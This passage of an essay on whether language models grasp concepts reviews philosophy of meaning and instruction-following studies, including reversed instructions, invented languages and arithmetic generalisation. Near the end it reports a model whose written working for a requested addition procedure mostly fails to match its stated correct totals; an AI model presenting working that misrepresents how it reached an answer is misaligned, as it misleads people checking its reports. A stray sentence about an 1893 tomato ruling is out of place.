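Schlangen thinks that adding images to text isn't enough. A program that prints "there is a tiger" whenever a picture has the right visual features produces what the norms of English require, which he calls "norm conformance". A person who sees a tiger ought to believe that there is one, and if she believes that, she ought also to believe that there is a four-legged animal. To tell a friend in English, she ought to say "there is a tiger". Her friend can object that it is a leopard, because tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, or ask who says that this is the right word. Schlangen uses "norm participation" for treating norms as reasons that speakers can give, ask for and dispute.

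People do this constantly. One study he cites found that about half of children's attempts to communicate between the ages of 12 and 18 months led to some repair. Another found that speakers of various languages tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In 1893, the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes.

A defender of the agreement view could reply that a sufficiently accurate system wouldn't need correcting. Schlangen answers that this assumes a single set of right answers, already in the data. There is no such set for "weed", or for whether the quoted note in the charity's inbox contains a threat. People have to agree on how to use these words, and sometimes the agreement holds only among the people who made it.

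In *Alone Together*, Beran (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for songs with "melancholic euphoria", a phrase he had made up. It gave fluent descriptions but mostly missed what he meant, although later versions made fewer bizarre suggestions. Beran thinks friends can work towards understanding such a phrase because they trust each other and can disagree productively. He calls the example anecdotal and draws no conclusion about whether chatbots have minds. Tests of agreement leave out cases like this one, where the phrase has no established use for the model to match.

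In 2022, Schlangen said that existing systems only conformed to norms. He thought a system would use language more meaningfully if it kept to a coherent set of norms, explained itself by them and responded to correction. Current chatbots do much of this within a conversation. But he also said that a system can't "suffer the consequences" of what it says, so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for what it says. Better explanations wouldn't meet this requirement, which concerns the system's standing.

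### Triangulation

The philosopher Donald Davidson combined contact with things and contact with people. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes two uses that Davidson made of this idea. The first concerns what a thought is about. When a child says "cat", the causes of her remark include the cat, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina, and nothing about her alone picks out one of them as what she is thinking about. If her father responds to the same cat, and they respond to each other's reactions, the two lines of causes meet at the cat. In the second, Davidson argued that only someone who communicates with another speaker can have the concept of objective truth, roughly the idea that things may not be as one takes them to be.

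Ludwig questions whether triangulation shows that language and thought are social, and Verheggen (2020) defends triangulation against him in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*. Davidson himself argued that a machine restricted to text couldn't use language meaningfully because it didn't deal directly enough with the things its words were supposed to be about.

The clerk and the model both receive a typed message and can respond to each other's verdicts on it, so triangulation can explain why "threat" applies to the message and not to some event in the model's circuits. It doesn't explain which feature of the message matters, since their matching reactions to an open threat would still be consistent with the physical-harm rule.

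### Asymmetric communication

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model can't take part in the practice however well it talks. He relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom to assert something is to take on a commitment. Other speakers keep score of what each person is committed to and entitled to say. When someone talks to a language model, Fenoglio says, only the human keeps score:

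- People alone decide whether the output is correct.
- People alone are accountable for what follows from it.
- The output has no standing unless a person takes it up.

Fenoglio thinks a more capable model wouldn't change this, and would only make it easier to forget. A richer internal picture of the world wouldn't help either, because it would be one more thing for people to interpret. A participant occupies a position in which others can challenge and sanction them, and in which they bear the consequences. He says that no behavioural evidence could show that a system occupies this position, and that he intends his view to have this implication. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

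This protects his view from any test result, but the view then leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask about grasp. We can't tell from the position of the charity's model whether it will recognise the next blackmail letter. A four-year-old is accountable for very little of what she says, yet she may know perfectly well what a dog is. Fenoglio could reply that adults correct her and treat her as a future participant. But they could treat a machine the same way, and whether it met his three conditions would then depend on how people chose to treat it.

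### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who knows a fair amount about arthritis but suspects that he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. It is natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, which he could hardly have had without the concept of arthritis.

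Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and private history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers complaints like his. His belief would be true there, and it wouldn't be about arthritis. Nothing inside the man is different, so which concept he has must depend partly on how the people around him use the word, a view called social externalism.

On this view, two people can share a concept while disagreeing about cases. A new clerk who flagged only threats of violence, but accepted correction from his colleagues, would have the ordinary concept of a threat and a false belief about what it covers. If a model that follows the physical-harm rule can be related to the staff in the same way, its failure to flag blackmail doesn't show that it has a different concept, such as that of a violent threat.

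The person who corrects someone's use of a word needn't be the one who determines what it means. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, discuss a student who learns the word "synecdoche" from a teacher. The student relies on the teacher for information, but the best experts in rhetoric determine what the word means when the student uses it, and the teacher defers to them too.

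### Butlin's chatbots

As Søgaard reports, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots can share our concepts although bare language models can't. His argument starts from what a system is for. Developers trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so it needed information about the word "rash" but none about rashes. It correctly answered 64.3 per cent of the questions on a trivia test, but he thinks it could have done this by learning which sentences are common. A medical chatbot has to work out what is wrong with the person typing, so it needs to represent the rash itself.

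To have concepts, the chatbot must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that someone's skin is red and that a plant is green, it must be able to represent that the person's skin is green. Butlin expects a good medical chatbot to have this ability, because such a chatbot has to form hypotheses and ask questions to test them.

A chatbot has never had a headache, but social externalism allows people to have concepts of things they understand badly. Suppose the chatbot calls a mark from a felt pen a "tattoo" and a user corrects it. Butlin thinks that if it then uses the word as the user does, we have reason to say it has our concept of a tattoo.

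Søgaard objects that a language model also meets Butlin's conditions if the experts include the people who wrote its training text. Counting them all as experts seems too generous, because some of them think they have arthritis in their thighs. A system that only predicts text should continue a confused patient's letter in the same confused way.

Søgaard also asks us to suppose that developers set out to turn a language model into a chatbot but find that it needs no changes. The model and the chatbot then have identical parameters, yet Butlin must say that only the chatbot has our concepts, which Søgaard finds absurd. But Burge's two patients are also internally identical and have different concepts, so anyone who accepts Burge's example has already accepted this kind of result.

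It is harder to say what a general-purpose assistant is for on Butlin's account. He counts only purposes that shaped a system, not uses people find for it later, so the charity's decision to sort its mail with the model does not count. Whether the model represents threats depends on whether its developers had already trained it on a task that required recognising them.

### Whether a model defers

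The staff can look for deference if it is a disposition to match one's use of a word to that of people who know better. Accepting a correction isn't enough, since a system might accept any correction. In the table, the charity's solicitor explains the blackmail about the photographs, a tenant objects to a letter, and the manager changes the office procedure.

| What the model is told | If it defers | If it agrees with anybody |
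|---|---|---|
| The solicitor says that the blackmail is a threat, because it names a harm and demands a signature | It accepts this, says it was wrong before and flags the blackmail about debts too | It accepts this |
| A tenant says that a rent reminder is a threat, because it upset him | It disagrees and gives a reason | It calls the reminder a threat |
| The manager asks it to flag rent reminders from now on | It flags them without calling them threats | It flags them and calls them threats |

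The third row matters because following a new instruction can look like learning what a word means. The man with the sore thigh says that he was mistaken, not that he will use "arthritis" the doctor's way to humour her. A correction made in conversation also usually doesn't change the model's weights, so it may be gone the next day unless the software stores it. Someone who forgot every correction overnight might defer sincerely each time and still never come to use the word as others do.

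Some philosophers would say that even the middle column shows too little. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, that models lack these intentions, and that neither deference nor conceptual role can replace them. *Reference without Deference* holds that speakers can share what their words are about without deferring to anybody, and that Burge never thought otherwise. Ostertag (2025), in *LMs and Externalism*, says that if deference is unnecessary, nothing would stop a model's words from referring, but calls that condition "a big if".

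Much of this dispute is about words rather than concepts. Steffen Koch argues that a name in a model's output refers to whoever it referred to in the training text. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks this approach is needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but allows that its outputs can be true or false. Even if Koch is right, this wouldn't show that a model has concepts, since the names in a telephone directory also refer to people and the directory has no concept of them.

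### Where the authors stand

Søgaard sorts the debate by which kinds of meaning each side thinks language models have. Inferential meaning concerns how expressions relate to one another, as "car" does to "vehicle", and referential meaning concerns how they relate to things. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| What models have, on this position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
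| Patterns of word forms and no meaning | Bender and Koller; Searle, with his Chinese room |
| Inferential meaning only | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Inferential meaning, and reference through an internal structure that resembles the world's | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Inferential meaning, and reference through links to the people who use the words | Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) |
| Inferential meaning, with reference for chatbots only | Butlin |
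| Inferential meaning, and reference through both internal structure and links to people | Søgaard now |

Søgaard thinks links to people can't be sufficient, because a model that had learnt only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same links as a good one. He also imagines two models, trained on the same text, that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has connected "door" with slamming and the other with Benny, and the first seems to understand the sentence better. His mixed position allows names to get their reference mainly from other speakers, and colour words mainly from internal structure.

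Nissani clearly belongs in the first row. Fisher is harder to place, because she denies that models have concepts like ours but leaves open whether they can reason abstractly. Piantadosi and Hill fit their row imperfectly, because they think the right relations between concepts can determine reference. Schlangen and Fenoglio don't fit in any row, because none of Søgaard's distinctions concerns whether a speaker can be challenged and held responsible for a mistake.

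### What each demand predicts

If concepts need contact with things, a text-only model should do worst on concepts that people grasp through how things look, sound or feel, even if it talks about them faultlessly. Adding images should help more with "lavender" than with "treaty". The charity could test this by sending the model a photograph of the manager's daughter leaving school, with no words. A system that had learnt to recognise threats only as a kind of sentence would not recognise the threat. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a system that had learnt the role of "threat" from text should recognise it once it could tell what the picture showed.

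Norm participation predicts what happens after a disagreement. A participant who withdraws a judgement should also withdraw what she based on it. If the model accepts that the warning about the cable wasn't a threat, it should stop recommending that the charity report the sender to the police. It should also keep its judgement when the objection is bad. Two models could score the same on the eight messages and differ completely in how they respond to objections. Fenoglio's version predicts no difference, because he thinks no behaviour could show that a model had become a participant.

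Social externalism makes mistakes more informative than correct answers. Suppose two models both miss the blackmail about the photographs, and the solicitor explains to each why it is a threat. The first then recognises threats of exposure, dismissal and eviction that nobody has mentioned, while the second only adds photographs to its list of threats. The two models scored the same before the explanation, but only the first responded to it as Burge's patient did.

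## Whether models respond to what an instruction says or to habit

The predictions about corrections and photographs all assume that the model's output depends on its instruction. But a model trained on thousands of inboxes sorted for threats could flag threats in any inbox, whatever the manager typed. Its flags would then be no evidence that it had understood her sentence, though it might recognise threats very well.

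A researcher can test for habit by keeping the message fixed and changing the instruction to one that makes the familiar answer wrong. Suppose a model flags threats out of habit, and the message is "Pay me by Friday or I will hurt you." Asking for messages that mention a deadline does not expose the habit, because flagging this message is still correct. Asking for messages that contain no threat does expose it, because the model flags the message when it should leave it.

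Reversing the instruction shows whether the word "no" made a difference, but not whether the model has the right concept of a threat. A model that counts only physical harm as a threat could reverse its answers perfectly, and would then flag the polite blackmail as a message without a threat.

### What the standard benchmarks check

Researchers usually measure instruction following without reversing anything. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this work, starting with IFEval, a 2023 benchmark. It has about 500 prompts with 25 types of requirement, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning AI at least three times. A program checks the answers, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

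A program can check only surface features of a text, such as its length. If an instruction asks for at least 400 words, 400 words of nonsense will pass. A model that usually writes 500 words will also pass, even if the requirement had no effect on its answer, because the program doesn't compare that answer with what the model would have written without the requirement.

Later benchmarks are harder, mostly because they add more requirements or longer conversations. Kutomanov reports these results:

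| Benchmark | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF (2024) | One more requirement at each of three turns | o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7% |
| IFScale (2025) | Up to 500 words to include in a business report | The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500 |
| AgentIF (2025) | Long instructions from real software agents | The best model fully followed fewer than 30% |
| AdvancedIF (2025) | Expert-written dialogues with up to 20 criteria, all of which count | GPT-5 passed 77.9% |
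| SEQUOR (2026) | Requirements that last for 50 turns | Accuracy fell by over 11% with one requirement and over 38% with several |

Newer models probably score higher, but even a perfect score would mainly show that a model can keep track of many requirements at once. AdvancedIF comes closer to testing concepts because its criteria can concern content, but it relies on another model to judge the answers, and such judges can be lenient. In one experiment that Kutomanov describes, models received ten instructions at once, and a judge model passed 65.7 per cent of the answers while a program passed 21.3 per cent.

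In another, more informative change to IFEval, researchers presented each task in several close variants, for example with a paraphrase or a distracting addition, and gave credit only if a model solved them all. Scores fell by up to 61.8 per cent of their original value, and by 18.3 per cent even for GPT-5, the most robust model. A model that had grasped the requirement should have lost very little.

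### Prompts that hardly mattered

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2022), Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested whether the meaning of an instruction affects how well a model performs a task. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers wrote more than 30 prompts for this task. Some were good instructions, such as one asking whether the first sentence justified the second. Others were irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling fish flakes placed between the two sentences, or misleading, such as a question about whether the text was sports news.

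The models then learned the task from a few labelled examples, and they learned about as fast with many of the irrelevant and misleading prompts as with the good ones. This held for models with up to 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Instruction-tuned models often gave the right answers under bad prompts even without examples.

The first result is less surprising because the labelled examples showed the models what the task was, so the models could ignore the prompt. The result without examples is stronger evidence against the idea that models grasp their instructions, because those models answered a question the prompt had not asked.

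In 2023 Webson, Pavlick and colleagues gave similar prompts to people. Like the models, people ignored irrelevant text and did the obvious task, so doing this isn't evidence that a model lacks understanding. But when the prompt was misleading, people did what it said and the models didn't. Comparing instructions that call for different answers is therefore more useful than testing irrelevant text, such as the prompt about fish flakes, which doesn't call for any answer.

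In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), John Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on responses without the instructions. In direct comparisons, the resulting models beat ordinary instruction-tuned ones about 43 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that they were equally good. Models trained only to write poems on request also wrote recipes on request. The researchers also got a base model to follow instructions by adjusting its word probabilities with three hand-written rules, which made it more likely to stop as its answer got longer, discouraged repetition and changed the odds of 15 words.

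Those three rules don't mention recipes, so the base model must already have learned to link a request for a recipe with a recipe. Instruction tuning is therefore unlikely to supply a model's concepts. It seems mostly to bring out what the model learned from predicting text. But a recipe is also what usually follows a request for one, so Hewitt and colleagues' comparisons don't show what the same models would do if an instruction went against habit.

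### Wrong answers on request

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested whether models respond to what an instruction says or to habit, using five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of instruction-tuned models. The standard instructions asked for the right option in a multiple-choice question, the sentiment of a text, or the answer to an arithmetic problem. The non-standard ones asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer. Each instruction had three wordings, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

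To distinguish failing to follow an instruction from being unable to do the task, the researchers used only the problems that a model got right under the standard instruction. The failure rate is the share of these problems on which the model still gave the standard answer when told to do otherwise. If a model classifies 80 reviews correctly but still gives the true sentiment for 76 of them when asked for the opposite, its failure rate is 95 per cent.

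The table shows one of the three datasets for each task. Each cell gives accuracy under the standard instruction, then the failure rate, both in per cent.

| Parameters | School reading questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70 / 96 | 82 / 94 | 9 / 61 |
| 2 billion | 81 / 98 | 85 / 84 | 6 / 22 |
| 4 billion | 91 / 81 | 89 / 37 | 48 / 20 |
| 9 billion | 93 / 25 | 90 / 50 | 78 / 5 |
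| 27 billion | 95 / 4 | 92 / 9 | 97 / 18 |

The smallest model could distinguish good reviews from bad ones but almost never gave the opposite answer when asked to. An ordinary test would not have shown this, because the smallest model's accuracy on reviews was only ten points below the largest model's.

The results in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. A model that picked at random would fail 25 per cent of the time with four options and 50 per cent of the time with two labels. The model with 9 billion parameters failed at almost exactly these rates. Its rates are averages over three wordings, so it may not have been guessing, but they don't show that it followed the instruction either. Only a failure rate well below chance shows that, and the largest model achieved one on both tasks.

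The arithmetic results are weaker evidence. Only the original answer counts as a failure, so a low failure rate doesn't mean that the model doubled anything. The 2-billion-parameter model also solved only about 11 of the 180 problems in the first place, which doesn't fit Farajidizaji and Raina's remark that small models are competent at every task.

Failure rates depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57 per cent, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, which means the highest and lowest rates were at least 82 points apart. All three wordings asked for the opposite of the true sentiment, so a person who understood one would have understood the others.

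These results are strong evidence that the largest model doesn't just do the usual task whatever the instruction says, but they don't show that it grasped "opposite". Every reversed instruction for the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks contains "opposite", "incorrect" or "incorrectly", and none of the standard ones does. A model could therefore pass by switching its answer whenever one of those words appeared. Such a model would fail on an instruction like "Do not give the opposite sentiment". Whether a model that doubles small numbers would also double enormous ones is a separate question.

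### Languages that nobody had written

Even when a familiar task is reversed, the answer is still in familiar words. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, wanted correct answers to be unlike any ordinary text, so they described invented languages to models without giving any examples of the output. They took the strong version of "stochastic parrot", a well-known label for language models, to mean that surface patterns, such as which words occur together, explain everything a model does.

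They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base model Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule. The rules fall into three families.

The first family of prompts asked for stories of about 20 sentences. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for one, but listed letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as "qw". The third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models just echoed their prompts, the last two would have produced similar text. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0 per cent for the first prompt, 0.2 per cent for the second and 57 per cent for the third. For OLMo, the figures were 0, 3 and 33 per cent. Llama barely used the pairs, and the difference between its results for the last two prompts could easily be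 due to chance.

Exposure to the pairs therefore doesn't explain why the other models used them. However, the measure counts only letter pairs, so a page of "qwqwqw" would get an excellent score. The result doesn't show that any model wrote an actual story.

In the second family, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In a stricter version, the added verb had to be unrelated in meaning and feel random. The researchers compared the verbs in each pair using a standard measure of similarity, on which related words score close to 1. Under the first version, the median was around 0.9 for every model, so the models had mostly ignored "irrelevant" and added something close to a synonym. Under the stricter version, the published scores imply medians between about 0.17 and 0.34.

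That is a large change in the requested direction, even though neighbouring words strongly tend to be related. But choosing verbs at random would do just as well, without judging which verbs are relevant. The automatic check also didn't record whether the ending was on the added verb. In one output, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which puts the ending on "loved" instead of the added verb, "sleep".

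The third family of tasks, translation, had answer keys. In the hardest task, about 17 rules turned English into digits and punctuation. A 0 separates words. Any pronoun is 3, 5 makes it female and 4 makes it possessive, so "her" is 354. A male parent is 7, so "mother" is 75, and 6 makes it possessive, giving 756. "Cat" is 8. "To be" is 9, and 5 also marks the past tense, so "was" is 95. "Her mother's cat was" becomes 354075608095, and an added exclamation mark expresses happiness.

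In an easier translation task that used letters, all five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. This proves little, because the sentence to be translated and the answer had many letters in common, so a model could beat a random string by copying. The digit task prevents this by spelling out the numbers in the prompt as words. On that task, Qwen with written reasoning had a median similarity to the key of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. OLMo had scored 85.6 per cent on IFEval, so a high IFEval score didn't guarantee a good result on the digit task.

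Qwen occasionally matched an answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. An exact match is very hard to explain by the model having seen similar strings, so they have a strong case against the parrot view as they define it. They claim only that some such behaviour exists, and don't say what kind of representation produces it.

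Many deviant rules are still consistent with their tests. For example, both English sentences in the digit task use "was". A model that treated 95 as the code for that one word would match the key, even if it had no general rule for the past tense and would have failed on "slept".

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested whether instructions could control the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They gave six openly available models 300 questions from mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions:

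- use a particular language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a set disclaimer
- use JSON, a structured data format
- write only in capitals
- avoid commas

In one condition the instruction applied to the reasoning, and in the other it applied to the final response.

On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3 per cent of the time in the final response but only 15.6 per cent of the time in the reasoning. The best model's rates were 78.7 and 25.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON.

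This study accounts better than IFEval for what a model would have done without the instruction. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that a model would meet it about 20 per cent of the time without being given one. A score near 20 per cent therefore suggests that the model ignored the limit.

The comparison also rules out the explanation that a model fails because it can't tell capitals from small letters, since it can write its final answer in capitals. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to use fewer than five words of reasoning for 10 + 5. It began by noting that "the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which already broke the limit.

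A model might also have understood what capital letters are but misunderstood where the instruction applied. For example, it might take "when reasoning, use capitals" to mean that the text the user reads should be in capitals. Checking whether the final responses in the reasoning condition were in capitals would help to distinguish this misunderstanding from habit.

### Load and habit

Some of these may be failures of performance rather than competence. The model may have too much to do at once, or another response may be too well practised.

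People fail in this way too. In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked people to name the ink colours of printed words, such as "red" printed in blue. They took about 110 seconds to name a hundred, compared with about 63 seconds for a hundred coloured squares. Reading is so well practised that it interferes with naming the colour, even when people understand the instruction.

The comparison with Stroop's experiment is a weaker defence of the smallest Qwen models than it may seem. People in the experiment were slow, but they usually named the right colour and often corrected their mistakes. The smallest model gave the familiar answer more than nine times in ten on film reviews. However, the model had no chance to take longer. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off written reasoning and, for sentiment and multiple choice, read the answer from the model's scores for its first token. It had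 to work out the sentiment and reverse it in a single step, like a person who must name the colour the instant the word appears.

Such a model may need written reasoning. In the digit language, Qwen with reasoning scored at least ten times as high as the same model without it. Both versions had the same rules and sentences, so the one without reasoning may have failed because it couldn't keep track of 17 rules while writing the answer. Reasoning could instead have supplied something the model lacked. But a person who can do long division only on paper still knows how to do it, and it would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard.

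Kutomanov measured load more directly. He gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The rules were equally hard and independent of one another. The model made 95 per cent of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. If it fails to apply the fortieth rule, the likely cause is the length of the list, since it could apply the same sort of rule on a shorter one. Another 2026 study that he describes gave five models up to 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, almost every answer from every model contained a mistake.

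The models in ReasonIF also tended to follow instructions about their reasoning less often on harder datasets, meaning those where they got fewer answers right, although each correlation rests on only five datasets.

Anyone can blame any failure on load or habit, so a defender of the model should say in advance what would fix it. If load is the cause, shortening the list should help, and so should repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, repeating the instruction there brought compliance back to between 90 and 100 per cent in many cases. Neither change should help a model that counts only violence as a threat, because it will miss the blackmail even if that is the only message and the instruction has six words.

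By this standard, there is good reason to think the ReasonIF models have an ability that habit conceals, because they often followed the same instructions in their final responses. There is some reason to think the same of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which followed some wordings much better than others. There is little reason to think so of the smallest Qwen, because nobody has yet found conditions in which it reliably reports the opposite sentiment.

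Following instructions can also be a habit. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, argues that evolution biased people towards doing what others tell or show them. People can often do a new task correctly the first time after hearing it described, while macaques need many trials to learn even simple pairings. In one earlier experiment, children copied the pointless steps in a demonstration and chimpanzees skipped them. Kumar compares the human bias to instruction tuning. The paper proposes a hypothesis and reports no new experiments, but the comparison suggests that a model which obeys a strange instruction may only be showing a trained habit of obedience.

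Such a habit can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't determine what the model should do. A clerk who is eager to please but knows no Finnish can't carry out an order in Finnish. A model has to use what this particular instruction says to return twice the answer, or to put 354 for "her". It is less clear how much the model has to grasp to do this. A dog that fetches whatever its owner points at is responding to the pointing, not just the smell of the ball, but few people would say it has the concept of a request.

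## Whether agreement holds when a rule is carried to new cases

A model that doubles small numbers on request may still fail to double very large ones. To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers test it on cases outside the range of its training. In arithmetic, they usually make the numbers longer. Length generalisation means success on inputs longer than any in the training data.

Suppose developers train a small network on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. Addition gives the same answers on those sums as a rule that goes wrong from the sixteenth digit, so only sums of longer numbers can distinguish the two. The same reasoning applies to "threat", with new kinds of harm in place of longer numbers, but we can calculate the right answer to a sum without a panel of judges.

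A system that passes the test may still be following a rule that departs from the intended one in later cases, such as a version of quus with a higher threshold. Failing the test doesn't settle whether the system grasps the concept either. An accountant who tried to add two 35-digit numbers in her head would almost certainly get the answer wrong, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what addition is.

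### From Kripke's argument to a test

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use Kripke's argument to criticise the way researchers evaluate language models. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns what expressions mean only from the way people use them in its training text.
2. Any finite record of use fits many different rules.
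3. So success on cases like those in training doesn't show that the model has learned the intended rule.
4. A set of harder test cases is also finite, so success on it doesn't show this either.
5. Researchers should therefore also test the abilities that take a thinker from particular cases to general rules.

They name two such abilities. Abstraction replaces particular numbers with variables, which gives a formula that works for other numbers. Recursion applies a procedure to its own output as many times as the case requires.

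They also conclude that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite use. This doesn't follow, because children have finite histories too. Kripke's argument therefore can't explain why a model would fail where a child succeeds. Barman and colleagues point out that other people hold a speaker to a rule by correcting the speaker's mistakes, while a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed list of past judgements. But they admit that this practice of correction doesn't show what ability produces the right answers.

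Step 4 also counts against their own tests, because those contain a finite number of problems. But the tests have a practical advantage. A formula covers indefinitely many cases, so one wrong formula can reveal a misunderstanding that would go unnoticed in a thousand right answers.

Their most useful suggestion is that the way a system fails can help show whether it has learned a rule. A system that has the rule but runs short of memory or precision should get gradually worse as the cases get harder, while one that has learned only what works in its training range should collapse just beyond it. They trained several small models on sums and found such collapses. The table gives the percentage of sums that some of these models got exactly right.

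| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

The network without column labels seems to have lacked a way to line up longer numbers more than a way to add them. Its results in the first row look like a rule that stops where training stopped, since a child who gets 94 per cent of 15-digit sums right on paper doesn't get nearly all the 16-digit ones wrong. But in the last row, where labels showed which column each digit belonged to, the same range of examples was enough for the network to get most slightly longer sums right, even though the labels contain nothing about adding or carrying. Lining up the columns is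 part of doing a sum, so the unlabelled network's method still has a gap, but a much smaller one than having no grasp of addition.

### Formulas and enormous numbers

To test abstraction, Barman and colleagues took 214 school word problems and wrote a second version of each, with a different story and numbers but the same structure. In one problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. In the second version, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. The formula for both is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, which gives $18 for Janet and $3,485 for the laboratory.

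Each model solved the second version directly. Separately, it wrote a formula for the first version and then had to apply that formula to the numbers from the second. In the extended condition, the largest number in each problem had 13 digits.

| Percentage correct | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving directly | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Using its own formula | 86.9 | 72.0 |
| Using its own formula, extended numbers | 43.5 | 30.4 |

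The two models appear equally good when they answer directly, but the smaller one falls 15 points behind when they have to go through a formula. An ordinary test would not have shown this difference, which is the study's best evidence that direct answers can overstate how well a model handles the general case.

The drop with extended numbers is weaker evidence. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems, and got 181 of those right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with extended ones, although the formulas hardly changed. It scored almost the same, 45.3 per cent, when it was given the extended numbers already matched to their variables and solved the problem directly, without its formula. So the difficulty was probably the long arithmetic. The gap was wider for Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote correct formulas for over 85 per cent of the problems but used them correctly on 2.3 per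 cent of the extended ones. A person who knew that revenue is what's left times the price might do no better if they had to multiply 13-digit numbers with very little scrap paper.

### A procedure for adding

In the recursion test, the prompt gives a procedure for addition. At each step, the model adds the last digits of both numbers and any carry, writes the resulting digit at the front of the answer so far, and removes the two digits it has used. For 95 + 17, the first step gives 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. The second gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. Nothing is left to add, so it puts the carried 1 in front and gets 112. The model has to record the state of the sum at every step and then give the total.

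Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but 39 of 100 with 35 digits. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 to none. Barman and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B executed the procedure correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. The true count may be lower, because they report in their appendix that a more lenient check still found no correct execution.

In its records, Qwen3-32B crossed off the used digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. But it recorded the right carry in 49.4 per cent of them, about what it would get by always writing the same carry, and the right new digit in 14.2 per cent. For 55,900 + 40,560, it put a 0 in front of the answer at every step, finished with a record that gives 100,000, and then stated the correct total, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct totals matched the result of its recorded steps.

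Anyone who checked the model's totals by reading its working would have rejected nearly all the correct ones, so those totals must have come mostly from somewhere other than the recorded steps. The model may still be able to add, just as Wittgenstein's calculating prodigies can calculate without being able to say how they do it. But it was told to use a particular procedure, and it mostly produced something that only looked like that procedure.

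These experiments cover ten openly available models, from very small ones up to 70 billion parameters, on narrow tasks with no tools. They included none of the leading systems of 2026. Barman and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, and they say their word-problem results don't establish failure "under every computational regime". The original word problems come from a public collection that may be in the models' training data.

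### Swapped numbers and unfamiliar digits

Longer numbers aren't the only new cases. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 leading models of 2024 and early 2025 on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They argue that anything that has the rule should pass three tests:

- It should do as well on *B* + *A* as on *A* + *B*.
- It should do as well when other symbols replace the digits, such as Y for 7.
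- Its accuracy should never rise as the numbers get longer.

Scores fell most in the second test, from 99.8 to 7.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 98.9 to 16.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. A person with a key to the symbols and a sheet of paper would be slow but would probably get most of the sums right. The models' skill therefore depended heavily on familiar digits.

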